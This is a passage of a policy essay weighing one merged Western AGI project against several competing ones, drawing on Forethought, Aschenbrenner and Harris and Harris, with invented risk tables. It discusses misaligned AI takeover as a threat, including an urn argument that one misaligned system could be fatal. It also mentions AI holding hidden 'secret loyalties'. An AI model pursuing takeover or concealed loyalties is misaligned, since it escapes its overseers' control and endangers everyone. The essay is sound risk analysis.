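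A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit could be modest, because regulation might restrain separate companies anyway and competition sometimes rewards safety. The effects on China and on theft are harder to predict.

### How China might respond

A country with a long lead has less reason to hurry. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get far enough ahead of China to be able to pause when AI became dangerous, so going faster early on could reduce racing later.

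But China might merge its projects too. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is six months ahead and a merger makes its progress 50% faster. If China keeps its old pace, the American lead grows to twelve months after a year. If China also becomes 50% faster, the lead shrinks to four months, because China can now make six months' worth of progress in four. The United States would then have less time to pause than if neither country had merged its projects.

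A merger could also slow the United States down, since one project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, expected a merger to slow progress massively and considered this the most important point. One of the authors replied that bureaucracy would also make the project less competent at the time when competent safety work would matter most.

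China might try to hold the project back by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. This would also hurt China, which is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, according to research that Stewart summarised in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026. Even with a long lead, a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically hard to stop just before winning.

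### Fewer targets, stronger attacks

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and closer help from the government. One LessWrong reader illustrated the advantage with made-up numbers. If thieves have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project and a 33% chance with each of three separate projects, they have a 70% chance of stealing at least one model from the three. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to be below about 21%.

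One of the authors answered that security only has to be good enough, and expected that the US government could provide very strong security for two to five projects. A merged project might also be bigger than the companies it replaced. If three laboratories with 100 staff each became one with 1,000, spies would have more people to recruit.

Hadshar and Davidson also expect China to try harder, and perhaps sooner, to steal from a merged project. Another reader objected that a model with given abilities is equally worth stealing whoever built it. They replied that the merger itself would convince China that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate. This was probably a stronger argument in 2024. By September 2026, when the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the two countries as racing to build ever more powerful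 models, China would have learned less from a merger.

They conclude that a merger would do more to keep models away from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which has the skill to get past better defences and a strong reason to try.

### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger

Their main worry is concentrated power. A merged project would have no rival with equal expertise to expose misconduct or find secret loyalties in its AI, and no competing products to force it to sell its own best models. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

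The project's charter could limit its power, for instance by banning political lobbying. But the government could change the charter, and a very powerful project might ignore it. A company with rivals has to offer good products to survive, whatever the current policy is.

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought therefore guess that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they call the question very unclear and warn against confidence that a merger would help. They could be wrong if the government cannot secure several projects, if regulation fails to slow the companies, if China lacks the chips to respond, or if someone designs a single project with reliable checks on its leaders. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and have not modelled how the risks trade off. They are more confident that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version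 of the other.

Some LessWrong readers thought this gave too little weight to AI takeover. One adapted Bostrom's urn of inventions so that each AGI project draws either an aligned or a misaligned system. More projects mean more draws, and the reader thinks a single misaligned system could be fatal because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. If each project had a 5% chance of building a misaligned system, three independent projects would have about a 14% chance of building at least one.

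One author replied that a single good project might save the rest. It could prove that standard training methods produce dangerous AI, or find an alignment method others could copy. The author would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it, but accepted that this preference could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. In a later comment, the author had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. That seems reasonable, because the second project provides the first independent check, and each further project adds less checking but still adds to the race.

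### The case for one national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the opposite case in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to do a decade of AI research in about a year, during which a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that no private company could protect its models from a state that made stealing them its top priority. After a theft, the company's own precautions would hardly matter, because everyone's safety would depend on the thieves'.

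Aschenbrenner also thinks competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, while a merged project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. He argues that regulators would be too slow, because someone might have only days to decide whether ambiguous warning signs justify delaying a training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but thinks start-ups would do worse.

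His best argument is about who should be in command. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies have spent centuries developing courts, laws and military traditions that control armed force, whereas OpenAI's unusual board failed its first serious test. Nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons to restrain the government's use of its own.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, support his view of security after interviewing more than 100 specialists. They think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, so the United States has no lead until it secures them. They describe a plausible sequence in which a company gets close to superintelligence, and China copies its work, sabotages the company's project and finishes first. A national project would not automatically be secure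 either, because American data centres rely on Chinese components that could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage, and replacing the suppliers would take years.

Aschenbrenner's argument about command has a weakness. One check he relies on is that generals may refuse illegal orders, but he also says a chief executive could carry out a coup without employees' help because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president with AI soldiers would have the same advantage. Nuclear weapons don't pose this problem because a bomb cannot do the work of the army and civil service.

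Both sides agree that Chinese espionage is a serious threat and that one project could gain overwhelming power. Aschenbrenner thinks the government will inevitably take charge and should prepare as soon as possible. Hadshar and Davidson reply that it could work with several companies through contracts, as it does in defence. The market would also have room for at least two projects if AGI earned more than twice its training cost. To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, they suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

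### A worked example

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the risks combine.

| Danger | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 14% |
| Power grab | 12% | 6% |
| Catastrophic misuse | 2% | 4% |

If the dangers are independent, one project has a 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.98 = 77.6% chance of avoiding all three. Several projects have a 0.86 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 77.6% chance. If at most one of the dangers could happen, the chance would be 76% in both cases.

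Nobody can estimate these six risks to within three points, and changing any one of them by a few points is enough to decide which arrangement looks safer. If the chance of a power grab under one project were 15% instead of 12%, that project's total would fall to 75.0%, making several projects the safer arrangement. If the chance were 9%, the total would rise to 80.3%, and one project would be safer. A three-point increase in any other figure would lower the total for that arrangement by 2.4 to 2.7 points.

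The example also treats all three disasters as equally bad. Suppose a power grab is half as bad as the other two, perhaps because people would survive it and might later regain their freedom. If at most one disaster can happen, the expected loss is 18 for one project and 21 for several, so one project is better. The example leaves out war as well. If a merger added a separate 2% chance of a catastrophic war with China, the total for one project would fall to about 76.1%.

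### The assumptions that matter most

Some assumptions affect several of the figures at once. The table shows what happens when three of them change, again with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Changed risks | One project avoids all three | Several projects avoid all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is harder | Takeover: 20% with one, 28% with several | 69.0% | 65.0% |
| Alignment is easier | Takeover: 5% with one, 7% with several | 81.9% | 83.9% |
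| Takeoff is faster | Power grab: 10% with several | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Takeoff is slower | Power grab: 4% with several | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Attack beats defence | Misuse: 6% with one, 12% with several | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Defence beats attack | Misuse: 1% with one, 2% with several | 78.4% | 79.2% |

When alignment is hard, the extra danger from racing outweighs the protection that rivals give against a power grab. This probably explains much of the critics' disagreement with Hadshar and Davidson. But if a merger made China race harder, the takeover risk under one project would rise. If it rose from 10% to 13%, several projects would again be safer on the starting figures.

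A fast takeoff weakens the case for several projects because one of them may pull so far ahead that the others can no longer restrain it. The world would then have faced the dangers of a race and still ended up with a single controller. A fast takeoff might also make a power grab by a merged project more likely, but the table leaves out this effect.

The balance between attack and defence matters for more than misuse. If defenders have the advantage, well-behaved AI systems can contain a misaligned one, and a stolen model does less damage. Early evidence on hacking is mildly encouraging. Epoch AI data that Stewart highlighted in October showed no rise in cyber incidents since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. But that is only a few months, and evidence about hacking is a poor guide to how well people could defend themselves against engineered diseases.

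### Concentrating first and sharing later

The best arrangement may change over time. If most of the danger of AI takeover comes during takeoff, a single project could manage those years and then share power. Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence freely once the "initial peril" has passed, and compares this to Boeing, which used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Harris and Harris want an "offramp" that would eventually put the technology in the hands of ordinary Americans.

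On the starting figures, concentrating power first is better than having several projects throughout only if there is less than a 12% chance that the project's leaders seize power or refuse to give it up. That would be difficult to guarantee because, as with a coalition's temporary rules, the leaders would have to keep their promise to give up power after takeoff, when the project might no longer need anyone who could enforce that promise. They could also say sincerely that the danger was not over, since nobody can define in advance exactly when it will end.

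The Boeing comparison doesn't solve this problem, because the American government didn't give up any military power when airlines bought the 707. The Quebec Agreement, Aschenbrenner's model for cooperation among allies, is more worrying. In that agreement, signed in 1943, Britain and the United States promised to pool their work on the atomic bomb. In 1946, once the bomb existed and the war was over, Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

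A promise to share is more believable if part of the sharing happens immediately. Under one proposal from Forethought, a single project would do only the basic training of models and the safety tests. It would have to give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which the companies would adapt and sell. This would end the race to train larger models while giving customers a choice. But the project would keep the strongest model and would need outside inspectors to make sure its staff did not use that model for other purposes.

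The government could also start with several projects and merge them if the danger grew. This leaves more options open, because separating a merged project would be difficult once it was more powerful than the government. But the merger could come too late. Aschenbrenner warns that foreign spies would already have the secrets by then. Forethought expects that if a private company reached AGI first, its government would take over in a hurry and without involving allies. Planning a merger now, including how its leaders would answer to courts and legislators, would reduce that risk without committing anyone to merging.

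### What has changed since the study

Estimates of China's lag in AI in 2026 range from about three months to nine. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag had looked like two months. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had beaten leading American models at one kind of coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

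In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna mentioned a possible lag of three to six months in a letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months. Raschka's measure showed about three months in early December. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and skills.

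A three-month lead leaves little time to pause, so a merger that made China speed up would be harmful. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so China may be unable to match a pooled American effort. Hadshar and Davidson named this possibility as one way they could be wrong. Still, if Chinese developers can stay within months of the leaders with far fewer chips, then chips are clearly not the only thing that matters.

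One possible reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, so a merger would do little to prevent it unless the project also restricted who could use its models. Such restrictions would leave the rest of the world with worse AI, which is one of the harms Hadshar and Davidson fear from a merger.

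The US government has become more involved without merging the companies. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). So far this fits Hadshar and Davidson's view that the government can be heavily involved while several projects continue. But Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project between late 2026 and 2028 may still come true.

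Support for public ownership now also comes from people who worry about concentrated private power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Nationalisation would transfer control from them to the president. Managers of a nationalised project would be much less able than Anthropic was to refuse the Department of War's demands.
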